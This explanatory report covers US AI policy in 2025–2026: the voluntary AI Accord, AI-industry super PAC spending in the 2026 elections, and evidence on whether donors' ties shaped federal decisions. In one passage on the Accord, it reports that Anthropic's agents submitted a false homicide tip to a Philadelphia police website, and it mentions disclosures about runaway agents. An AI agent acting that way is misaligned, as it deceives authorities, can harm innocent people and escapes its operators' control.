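The White House says it is working with industry to balance innovation and security. It gave no direct answer when asked in October how it would monitor the companies' actions. Zuckerberg called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards.

Sarah Myers West, a former AI adviser at the Federal Trade Commission who now co-directs the research group AI Now, thinks the government has gone backwards. She said Biden's voluntary commitments at least had specific guidelines for tests and public reports, and that self-regulation had consistently "failed to work". Her comparison is fair on public reporting but leaves out the Accord's promises on audits and boards. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a senior job on OpenAI's safety team, said the Accord was "no substitute for hard law" when a new generation of models arrives within weeks.

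Crowell & Moring sees the Accord as a move by the White House "in the other direction" from the June order. That is right about the Accord itself, which gives government testers no role. But Trump has not cancelled the reviews, so companies now have two voluntary schemes. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the Accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

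The administration's position on binding rules has not changed. Trump opposed new safety requirements for developers before the July attack and still does. The larger change in federal policy came in June, before any of these incidents were public, when officials responded to what Mythos could do. The incidents added pressure on the companies to supervise themselves by set dates. This is a substantive change, because in 2025 the White House did not ask developers for outside audits. It is a small step, though, and the companies can reverse it without breaking any law.

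The administration's response to Anthropic in October shows the limits of relying on promises. The company disclosed that its agents had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The White House said it expected full transparency, and that notifying the government and fixing the problem were "not optional". But Congress has passed no law requiring AI companies to report such incidents. States have begun to require reporting through laws like California's SB 53, and Trump has ordered federal agencies to look for state disclosure laws they can challenge.

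## What did AI money achieve in the 2026 elections?

Congress can decide whether states keep their own AI safety laws, so investors, AI companies and safety campaigners spent money on the elections of November 3, 2026. Two networks of super PACs did most of the spending. Leading the Future wants light national rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stricter ones. Candidates backed by Leading the Future won far more often than those backed by Public First, but mostly in uncompetitive seats.

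### The groups and their donors

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and soon had pledges of $140 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, also backs it. The network has a Republican arm, American Mission, and a Democratic arm, Think Big. It copied the approach of Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 rewarding friendly candidates and punishing hostile ones. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, used to be Fairshake's chief spokesman.

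Giving to both parties annoyed the White House. In October 2025, NBC News reported that the new group had irritated Trump's officials. A later NBC story, *AI, crypto and Trump super PACs stash millions to spend*, explains that the group was willing to support Democrats even though some of its donors were Trump's allies. Donors who wanted only to please the president would have given all their money to MAGA Inc., as the Brockmans did with an earlier $25 million.

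Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to opponents of regulation (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic does not allow the group to spend that money on elections. Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC network, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

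Anthropic's restriction matters less than it seems to, because a group that can spend Anthropic's money on public education has more of its other donations left for campaigns. Public First Action doesn't publish a list of donors, but Carson says they include employees of OpenAI and Google, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Despite their rivalry, the two networks both want some safeguards and protections for children online, according to the same article.

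A third group, Guardrails Alliance, joined in June 2026. Shaunna Thomas founded it to fight industry groups like Leading the Future, and it describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger rules.

Some of the campaigning was covert. Leading the Future has a nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. In May 2026 WIRED revealed that the nonprofit was paying TikTok influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. In June The Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies, connected Build American AI to a set of fake social media accounts. One of them, "JonathanDoomer", posed as a critic of AI while posting pro-China opinions and memes that encouraged violence to stop the technology. Build American AI's reply did not deny the connection, but said the accounts were not a "core part of their strategy".

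### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed (85%) had won when Bloomberg counted, with two races undecided. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates (59%) won. NDTV Profit carried Bloomberg's figures.

The spending totals are uncertain. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, found that all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, much less than the two networks' combined $117 million. The networks' totals probably include issue ads and spending on state races.

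The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. Crypto groups had already done this. In 2024, 82% of the candidates endorsed by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group with ties to the exchange Coinbase, had at least a 75% chance of winning, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Of the 39 candidates, 32 already held the seat.

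The *Election results* page of White's tracker counts a race as competitive if it is rated "toss-up" or "lean", meaning neither party has more than a slight advantage. By the morning after the election, news organisations had called 12 competitive races in which crypto or AI groups had spent money. The industries' side had lost nine of them, and had spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns and $28.3 million on winning ones.

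The losses fell mostly on crypto groups, which spent more than $64 million unsuccessfully trying to keep Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, out of the Senate. By White's figures for each race, AI groups spent only about $7 million on the losing side, more than half of it in South Carolina. She also counts Alabama's 2nd District as a loss. Public First helped a Republican win his primary there, but the Democrat won in November.

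The table lists the closer contests in which AI groups spent at least $250,000. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group separate from both networks. The Montana results come from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch.

| Race | What AI groups spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and an allied group: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
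| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R); Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against him | Flint lost |
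| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |

Most of the losers in the table were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, so their defeats are weak evidence that AI money put voters off. Guardrails Alliance did well partly because it opposed Republicans that year. It also helped unseat a Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, by supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres.

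Concentrating on safe seats made sense. In a district that always elects the same party, the primary decides who goes to Congress, few people vote in it, and a little advertising can make an unknown candidate familiar. Leading the Future supported three winners in the first Republican primaries in March, two in Texas and one in North Carolina. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that this all but guaranteed "three new pro-OpenAI lawmakers". It was wrong about the North Carolina winner, Buckhout.

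Sledge's analysis of federal records found that AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races by late October. By then, the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries.

A primary win is also weak evidence of what voters think of AI policy, because the advertisements often avoided the subject. One that American Mission ran for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned investing in technology to "defeat China", but did not mention AI (Texas Tribune, 2026).

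### Alex Bores in New York

AI groups spent more on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, than on any other congressional race. Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring, and the district is so Democratic that the primary practically decides the seat. One candidate, Alex Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act as a state assemblyman and promised to pursue AI regulation in Congress too.

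Think Big spent about $8 million against him. Super PACs with ties to Anthropic, and another funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, spent around $18 million supporting him, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). On June 23 he came second with 35% of the vote, behind Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who got 39%.

Neither network had supported Lasher, who won the nomination with endorsements from Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul and $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Leading the Future had spent $8 million to defeat the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Lasher had co-sponsored the act and wants a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

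The attack advertisements may have decided the race, which Bores lost by four points, but he could easily have lost without them. Lasher was the favourite, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in making such attacks look self-defeating, though, and the $18 million spent on Bores's side must have helped too.

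The fight also damaged Leading the Future. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman backed out of giving the group another $25 million. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the only Democratic donor it had named, said in October that he would not give again. That month Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Darline Graham in South Carolina

Senator Lindsey Graham died in July 2026, a month after winning the Republican nomination for another term. On Trump's recommendation, South Carolina's governor appointed the senator's sister, Darline Graham, who had never held elected office, to the seat. She narrowly won a new primary in August against Representative Ralph Norman, and many of his supporters never warmed to her.

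*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million to support her. White and Bloomberg put the figure at about $4.1 million. Her Democratic opponent, the paediatrician Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews won by 51.1% to 46.6% in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

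Carson said the result proved that "being pro-data center can't help you", but there were plenty of other reasons for it. Maayan Schechter, a reporter at South Carolina Public Radio, said in WFAE's *Annie Andrews' surprise Senate win shakes up SC politics* (2026) that Andrews had run a very good campaign about the economy, rural hospitals and housing costs in an ideal year for a Democrat. Some Republicans disliked the idea of a Graham dynasty. IBTimes UK's *Democrat Annie Andrews Crushes Trump's Senate Pick Darline Graham* (2026) reports that Graham had said in a debate that she was "not that informed on national security".

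The governor's race on the same ballot helps separate these explanations. Republican Alan Wilson won it by about four points, while Graham lost by about four. *In Democrats’ second Senate flip of the night* (Gioino, 2026) pointed out the difference on election night. The national mood cannot explain that gap, because it affected both candidates. Something about Graham or her campaign put off voters who were still willing to vote Republican. It could have been the AI money, but inexperience and a divided party are simpler explanations.

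The AI money was also a small part of the campaign. Republican-aligned groups spent about $27 million on the race and Democratic ones about $24 million, so AI groups paid for less than a fifth of the outside spending on Graham's side. The AI groups' spending probably did little to cause her defeat.

### Did AI decide votes?

Most Americans are worried about AI. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 57% of voters said its risks outweighed its benefits. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said it would do society more harm than good. Voters also restricted or rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Stan's count.

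Polls differ on how much this worry affected votes for candidates. In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. But earlier in the year, Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th, although its importance had grown the most.

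The companies' disclosures about runaway agents came between the two polls, which may explain part of the difference. The questions also differ, since respondents can call several issues a major factor but have to put them in order in a ranking. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, which people may oppose because of electricity bills or noise, whatever they think about AI safety.

Strategists in both parties nevertheless think AI hurt the Republicans. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". Bores called an alliance with the worst of the AI industry "kryptonite" for a campaign. Several winning Democrats, including Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa, the next governor of Texas, had made data centres a central campaign theme.

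Democrats won almost everywhere, though, and in South Carolina analysts pointed to the cost of living, diesel prices and the Iran war. In June, before the AI incidents, Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said he was "not convinced that AI is a top priority for voters". Nobody has yet published an analysis that separates AI's effect from those of other issues. Republicans probably lost some votes over AI, and it probably decided some contests in places with unpopular data centres, but it is very unlikely to explain why they lost both houses of Congress.

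### The new members, and the threat of spending

Two state legislators who helped write AI laws will enter the House in January 2027, both with help from Public First. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, will succeed Nancy Pelosi, who opposed SB 1047, in her San Francisco seat. Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him. Manny Rutinel, who unseated Evans in Colorado, helped write the state's law on AI discrimination, which Colorado replaced after xAI sued. They will have little power at first as new members, but few of their colleagues will know as much about how these laws work.

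The networks may have cared more about influencing other politicians than about winning seats. White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that a major purpose of the super PACs was to send a message to other candidates who might take a position on AI regulation. According to Kovacevich, Leading the Future's message was that it would attack anyone who led a push for regulation without consulting the industry, while Public First's was that it would support them. If this works, the effect will be bills that nobody introduces, which are very hard to count and do not appear in election results.

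Politicians' public behaviour suggests that the threat was fairly weak. After Leading the Future spent $8 million attacking Bores, Lasher promised to pursue Bores's agenda. Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, received more than $2 million in supportive advertising from Leading the Future and still came out in favour of state AI rules. Representative Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's biggest beneficiaries, said AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids", and called for federal guardrails.

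Other candidates the group supported agree with it. It spent nearly $600,000 on Representative Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who stressed the importance of preserving American innovation, and $259,000 on Jay Obernolte, whose FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding certain duties for AI developers. But a group that chooses candidates for their opinions will usually support people who already agree with it, so these cases do not show that its money changed anyone's mind.

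Politicians also have less reason to fear industry spending than they did after 2024. Crypto groups helped defeat Brown that year, and Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, said being against crypto was a good way to end a political career. Brown has now returned to the Senate despite the largest sum the crypto industry has ever spent on a single race. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, expects members of Congress to worry far more about angering voters over AI than about the AI industry's money.

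Leading the Future doesn't need to frighten every lawmaker, because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The group has just over $20 million left and says it will spend again in 2028. Guardrails Alliance has promised to oppose the candidates the industry backs.

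## How much of the policy outcome do the ties explain?

Federal AI policy since 2025 has mostly gone the way Sacks, Andreessen and Huang wanted, and all three sit on the president's science council. This does not show that their access produced the policy, because Trump may have chosen advisers who already agreed with him.

It was also hard to tell in Trump's first term whether donations had changed policy. Energy companies had given nearly $1 million to his 2016 campaign, and critics saw a later decision that helped the industry as repayment. Jörg Spenkuch of Northwestern University was not sure, because Trump had supported the industry from the start of his candidacy. "What we don't know is what would have happened if these corporations hadn't donated," he told Kellogg Insight (2017). Likewise, Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order at an Iowa rally in December 2023, six months before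 Sacks held a fundraiser for him.

But investors can also gain influence by helping elect people who already agree with them. Sacks co-sponsored a fundraiser for Vance's Senate campaign in 2022, and Vance has since opposed tighter government control of AI. Sacks may never have changed Vance's mind, but he helped the career of someone who shared his views.

### Rival explanations

Party ideology explains a good deal of the policy outcome. Kratsios told companies in 2018 that the government would regulate AI lightly, and Republicans had opposed business regulation long before that. Ideology explains the campaign against state AI laws less well. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium on those laws, partly because their party also believes in leaving such matters to the states.

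Fear of China explains why officials would not want to slow American companies down. However, the same fear is a reason to restrict chip sales to China, and the administration loosened those restrictions in 2025.

Officials also want economic growth and rising share prices. AI attracts a great deal of investment, so a president has reason to favour the industry even if nobody from it contacts him. The political scientist Charles Lindblom made this argument about business in general in 1977. This motive could explain almost any decision in the industry's favour, so its effect is very hard to test. It is only partly a rival to the explanation based on ties, because it is also a way for an industry to have power.

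Public opinion cannot explain the move away from safety rules, because most voters supported Biden's order and most now think AI's risks outweigh its benefits. It does help explain some of the industry's defeats, such as the Senate's vote against the moratorium. Before the incidents of summer 2026, though, voters ranked AI below most other issues, so Trump could go against their wishes on it without much political damage.

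### Do donations buy access or decisions?

Political scientists have tried for decades to find out what campaign donations achieve. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman explain why simple comparisons can mislead in either direction. Donors often give to politicians who agree with them, so a donation can seem to work when it had no effect. They may also give to undecided politicians, which can make donations seem useless even if they work.

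To avoid this, Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), ran a randomized experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In summer 2013, the group emailed the offices of 191 House members, all from one party, asking them to meet with about a dozen local campaign donors. It called these people donors in a randomly chosen third of the emails and constituents in the rest. The emails were otherwise the same.

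When the office knew that the visitors were donors, the visitors met the member of Congress or the chief of staff 12.5% of the time, compared with 2.4% when they were described as "constituents". These percentages represent eight of 64 offices and three of 127, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But if the label had made no difference, a gap this large would have arisen by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. The label mostly affected how senior the person at the meeting was, and had little effect on whether the group got a meeting at all (48% against 43%).

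The emails did not even say the visitors had given money to that member. Donors who give $25 million to a super PAC, as the Brockmans did, can probably expect at least as much attention.

The experiment provides very little evidence about decisions. Only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and Congress never voted on it. Even the finding on access may not apply everywhere. For *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to city governments in five states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. But cities usually have a legal duty to answer such requests, while a president can choose whose calls to take.

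Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Spenkuch looked for benefits to companies instead, and summarised their results for the Cato Institute. They collected data on nearly 3,000 firms and nearly 19,000 elections over more than three decades. Luck largely decides who wins very close races, so they compared the share prices of firms whose candidate barely won with those of firms whose candidate barely lost. The first group should have done better if politicians repaid donors with favours, but the two did about equally well. A second method, which used betting odds during Senate campaigns, gave nearly identical results.

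The study could rule out an average gain of more than 0.3% of a firm's value for each extra friendly politician. For a company worth $1 trillion, 0.3% is $3 billion, so the result doesn't rule out some very valuable favours. The comparison could also miss a policy that helps a whole industry, because firms that backed the loser would benefit too. Most of the money in the study came in small corporate donations to candidates, whereas the largest AI donors have given much larger amounts of their own money to super PACs.

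*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey, 2013) found a very different result in close special elections, which fill seats vacated between regular elections. Shares in firms that had backed the winner gained 1.7% to 6.8% relative to shares in firms that had backed the loser. Special elections are rare, so the larger study deserves more weight.

Donations therefore seem to buy access more reliably than policy decisions. Access still matters because an official who meets with a donor has less time for everyone else, and because people with access often learn about a policy while they can still change it. In May 2026, industry officials received a summary of Trump's testing order two days before he was due to sign it.

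### Lobbying over the text of rules

Research on federal regulations gives better evidence about decisions. Agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and invite and consider public comments, so scholars can compare the draft with the final version. Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that comments from businesses influenced the final rules, while comments from others did not.

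The White House budget office also reviews many rules before agencies issue them. *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (The Regulatory Review, 2020) found that more lobbying during this review was associated with more changes to a rule's text. Rules were likely to change significantly when only business groups lobbied. The article did not find a similarly strong effect when only public interest groups lobbied, but there were few such cases.

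Lobbyists can also reach officials before an agency publishes a draft rule. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, Yackee (2011) used government documents and a telephone survey to study 133 interested parties and 19 transport rules. She found that private conversations at this stage sometimes changed what the agency proposed, and may have helped persuade agencies to drop some rules.

Her study is the closest of these to the AI case, because Trump has set much of his AI policy by executive order. A president doesn't have to publish a draft order or ask for comments, so private conversations can affect it until he signs.

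More recent research suggests that agencies are less easily influenced. A 2026 review of this work by a University of Washington group, whose own study of AI comments is discussed below, describes an analysis of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. They may cite comments mainly to show a court that they have read them. In a separate survey, former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Some of companies' influence may therefore come from their knowledge, which can help an agency write a better rule.

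### Studies of influence on AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about how companies were influencing the US government. Experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and solutions officials think about, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They mentioned direct lobbying in 13 and funding for academics in 10, but considered donations and gifts important in only four. One expert said companies regularly told officials that the United States had to avoid regulation to win an "AI arms race" with China.

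Fear of China and industry influence may not be fully separate explanations. Officials have their own reasons to worry about China, but companies may have encouraged them to see safety rules as a threat to America's lead.

Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured US policy at that time. They worried more that capture would lead to weak rules, or none, than that large companies would use strict rules to shut out competitors. The researchers did not interview anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and one of them, Kevin Wei, was a fellow at RAND, which had helped with Biden's order. The interviews took place a year before Trump returned to office, so they cannot show whether capture has happened since.

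Companies can also use the language of safety to argue against regulation. One example in Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) is the claim that the science of testing AI is "nascent". OpenAI made this point to the government in 2023, and Amodei made it in 2024 when he argued against legislating "too prescriptively, too early" in California. Yew and Judge argue that companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises but too immature to support a law.

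This is a good description of the AI Accord, in which companies promised to audit themselves against standards they have yet to write. Amodei is a weaker example, because he later gave cautious support to an amended SB 1047 and his company endorsed SB 53. The claim about immature science may also be true. Yew and Judge say only that companies can have more than one reason to promote safety techniques, not that the techniques don't work.

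Another theory is that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this theory in the University of Washington study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and counted the sources each comment cited. In comments of the same length, universities included 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, and civil society groups included 2.3 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence of companies capturing regulators through public comments alone.

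Part of the difference may arise because companies leave the detailed arguments to trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did. Companies that can talk to officials privately also have less need for a thorough public comment. Citation counts do not show whose advice the agencies took.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), call capture of AI regulation an emergency. They listed 27 ways it can happen and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and to get around existing laws. The catalogue of tactics is useful, but the researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. A company that lobbies and fails can still add to the count. They also wrongly describe Trump's December 2025 order as banning state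 AI regulation, since the order could not cancel any state law.

### Testing the main episodes

A rough test of influence is whether officials changed course after hearing from an ally. The table applies this test to the main decisions since 2025. The last column gives other explanations that fit each decision.

| Episode | Who asked for what | Decision | Did it change after contact? | What else fits |
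|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Investors wanted it repealed | Repealed | No; Trump had promised this in 2023 | Party ideology |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz wanted protection for training on copyrighted work | Left out | No; allies lost | Courts were already considering the issue |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Sacks, Microsoft and Meta wanted it | Congress dropped it twice | No; allies lost | Public opinion; support for states' rights |
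| H20 and H200 chips for China, 2025 | Nvidia wanted to sell them | Allowed | Yes, soon after Huang met Trump | Trade talks with Beijing; revenue for the government |
| Blackwell chips for China | Nvidia wanted to sell them | Refused | No; ally lost | Fear of China |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz wanted state laws overridden | Signed | No, but companies had lobbied for months | Fear of China; growth |
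| Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, February 2026 | No known request from investors or rivals | Anthropic named a supply chain risk | No known contact | Contract dispute; dislike of Anthropic's politics |
| Testing order, May 2026 | Sacks wanted a shorter review | Postponed | Yes, hours after he called Trump | Trump's dislike of regulation; absent chief executives |
| Testing order, June 2026 | Bessent, Wiles and some AI companies wanted it revived | Signed with a shorter review | Yes | Fear of cyberattacks |
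| Accord, September 2026 | Amodei wanted outside evaluators and a coordinated slowdown | Voluntary controls and audits | Partly | The summer's incidents; public opinion |
| Antitrust exemption, autumn 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI wanted it | Not granted | No | Party ideology; fear of a cartel |
| Chips for foreign data centres, November 2026 | Nvidia wanted freedom to sell abroad | Tighter limits | Yes, against Nvidia, during the 11 days when Huang was not its chief executive | Fear of China; evidence of smuggling |

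The chip sales are the best evidence that a personal tie changed a decision. Officials had blocked the H20 three months before Huang met with Trump, and fear of China and objections from Republicans such as Senator Banks were reasons to keep blocking it. But Trump was negotiating with Beijing over trade, and allowing the sales gave him something to offer. Huang may have given Trump an argument for a concession he already had reasons to make.

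Sacks's call probably explains why Trump postponed the testing order on that day. It explains much less of the final policy, because the order Trump signed in June was nearly the same as the one he had postponed.

On safety rules for developers, the ties and the rival explanations would mostly lead to the same policy. A Republican president who worried about China and wanted growth might well have refused to regulate AI companies even if he had never met Sacks. It is therefore hard to attribute much of the general direction of policy to the ties, which probably had more effect on its details and timing.

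This test can miss influence in at least two ways. Sacks helped write the AI Action Plan as an official, so he did not need to change the administration's position from outside. Allies can also persuade an official to keep his position, which leaves no visible decision.

Comparing policy outcomes with companies' preferences can also exaggerate influence. Companies often disagree, so almost any decision will please one with access to Trump. OpenAI supported the testing order that Sacks objected to, and Nvidia and Anthropic wanted opposite policies on chips. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match one group's preferences without that group having captured the regulator.

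Sacks and the companies did worst when they needed Congress, where they twice failed to get the moratorium passed. Trump then signed an order that gave them a weaker version of it. They also lost some arguments inside the administration when another senior official cared strongly about the subject, as Bessent did about cyberattacks and chips. They did best when Trump could act alone and few other officials resisted, as one would expect if their main asset is access to him.

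### Are safety advocates seeking capture too?

Sacks makes the opposite accusation, that safety advocates and Anthropic captured policy under Biden and are still trying to. RAND helped draft Biden's AI order, which is more direct evidence that outsiders wrote policy than exists for most of Trump's AI orders. But here too, the ties may not have caused the policy. Biden's officials hired people from the network that Open Philanthropy funded, and they may have done so because they were already worried about AI.

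Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, gives the theoretical case for suspicion in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that laws written for a particular new technology tend to protect its largest companies, because those companies have the most at stake and the most expertise and so help to write the rules. He would rather rely on general law, such as fraud, contracts and compensation for harm, which is close to Sacks's position on liability.

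The theory has a long history, but it fits American frontier AI laws badly, since these put more duties on the largest companies than on small ones. In Wei and colleagues' study, only three of the 17 interviews mentioned companies using AI policy against competitors. One expert said that worries about barriers to entry made little sense when a training run could cost a billion dollars.

Another expert suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its rivals have to pay for it too. This could apply to Anthropic, which published a safety plan before SB 53 required one. The requirement would give the company a modest advantage over other large developers, though the law could still be good.

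Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that leads to a policy against the public interest, so nobody can prove it without deciding what the public interest is. The experts they interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation. RAND's help with Biden's order probably served the public if advanced AI could kill large numbers of people, but if that danger is imaginary, the order wasted some companies' time. Whether the accelerationists have captured the White House likewise depends partly on whether they are right that safety rules would do more harm than good.

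The safety camp has had too little success in Washington since January 2025 for capture to explain much of federal policy. It won government testing and research, but no binding rules on developers. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chips, and officials tightened them in November 2026, but Bessent, whose department helped write that rule, had his own reasons for wanting it. The match is no better evidence of Anthropic's influence than a decision in Nvidia's favor would be of Nvidia's.

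### Records that would settle more

White House phone logs could show whether Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump before or after he postponed the testing order. Drafts of the order, with dates and editors' names, could show who made the review voluntary and who cut it from 90 days to 30. Researchers could also compare drafts of the December 2025 order on state laws with papers that companies sent to the White House, much as Cruz compared Biden's order with RAND's recommendations.

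For Sacks, the most useful records would be the ethics office's advice on his waivers, a full list of the AI investments he kept, and a count of the days he worked. Calendars would show when Huang and other executives met officials, but they would be much more informative alongside a list of people who asked for a meeting and did not get one. Reporters tend to notice meetings held just before a big decision and miss the many that led to nothing.

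The public will have to wait for most of this. Under the Presidential Records Act, people can start requesting a president's records five years after he leaves office, which would be January 2034 if Trump serves his full term. They can already request records from agencies such as the Commerce Department, though officials can withhold some internal discussions.

Congressional committees can request records sooner. Democrats will control the committees from January 2027 and can issue subpoenas, but the White House can claim executive privilege and fight the subpoenas in court for months or years. Some conversations may also have left no official record. For example, Mike Davis's texts urging Trump to stay neutral on the moratorium became public because Davis talked about them.
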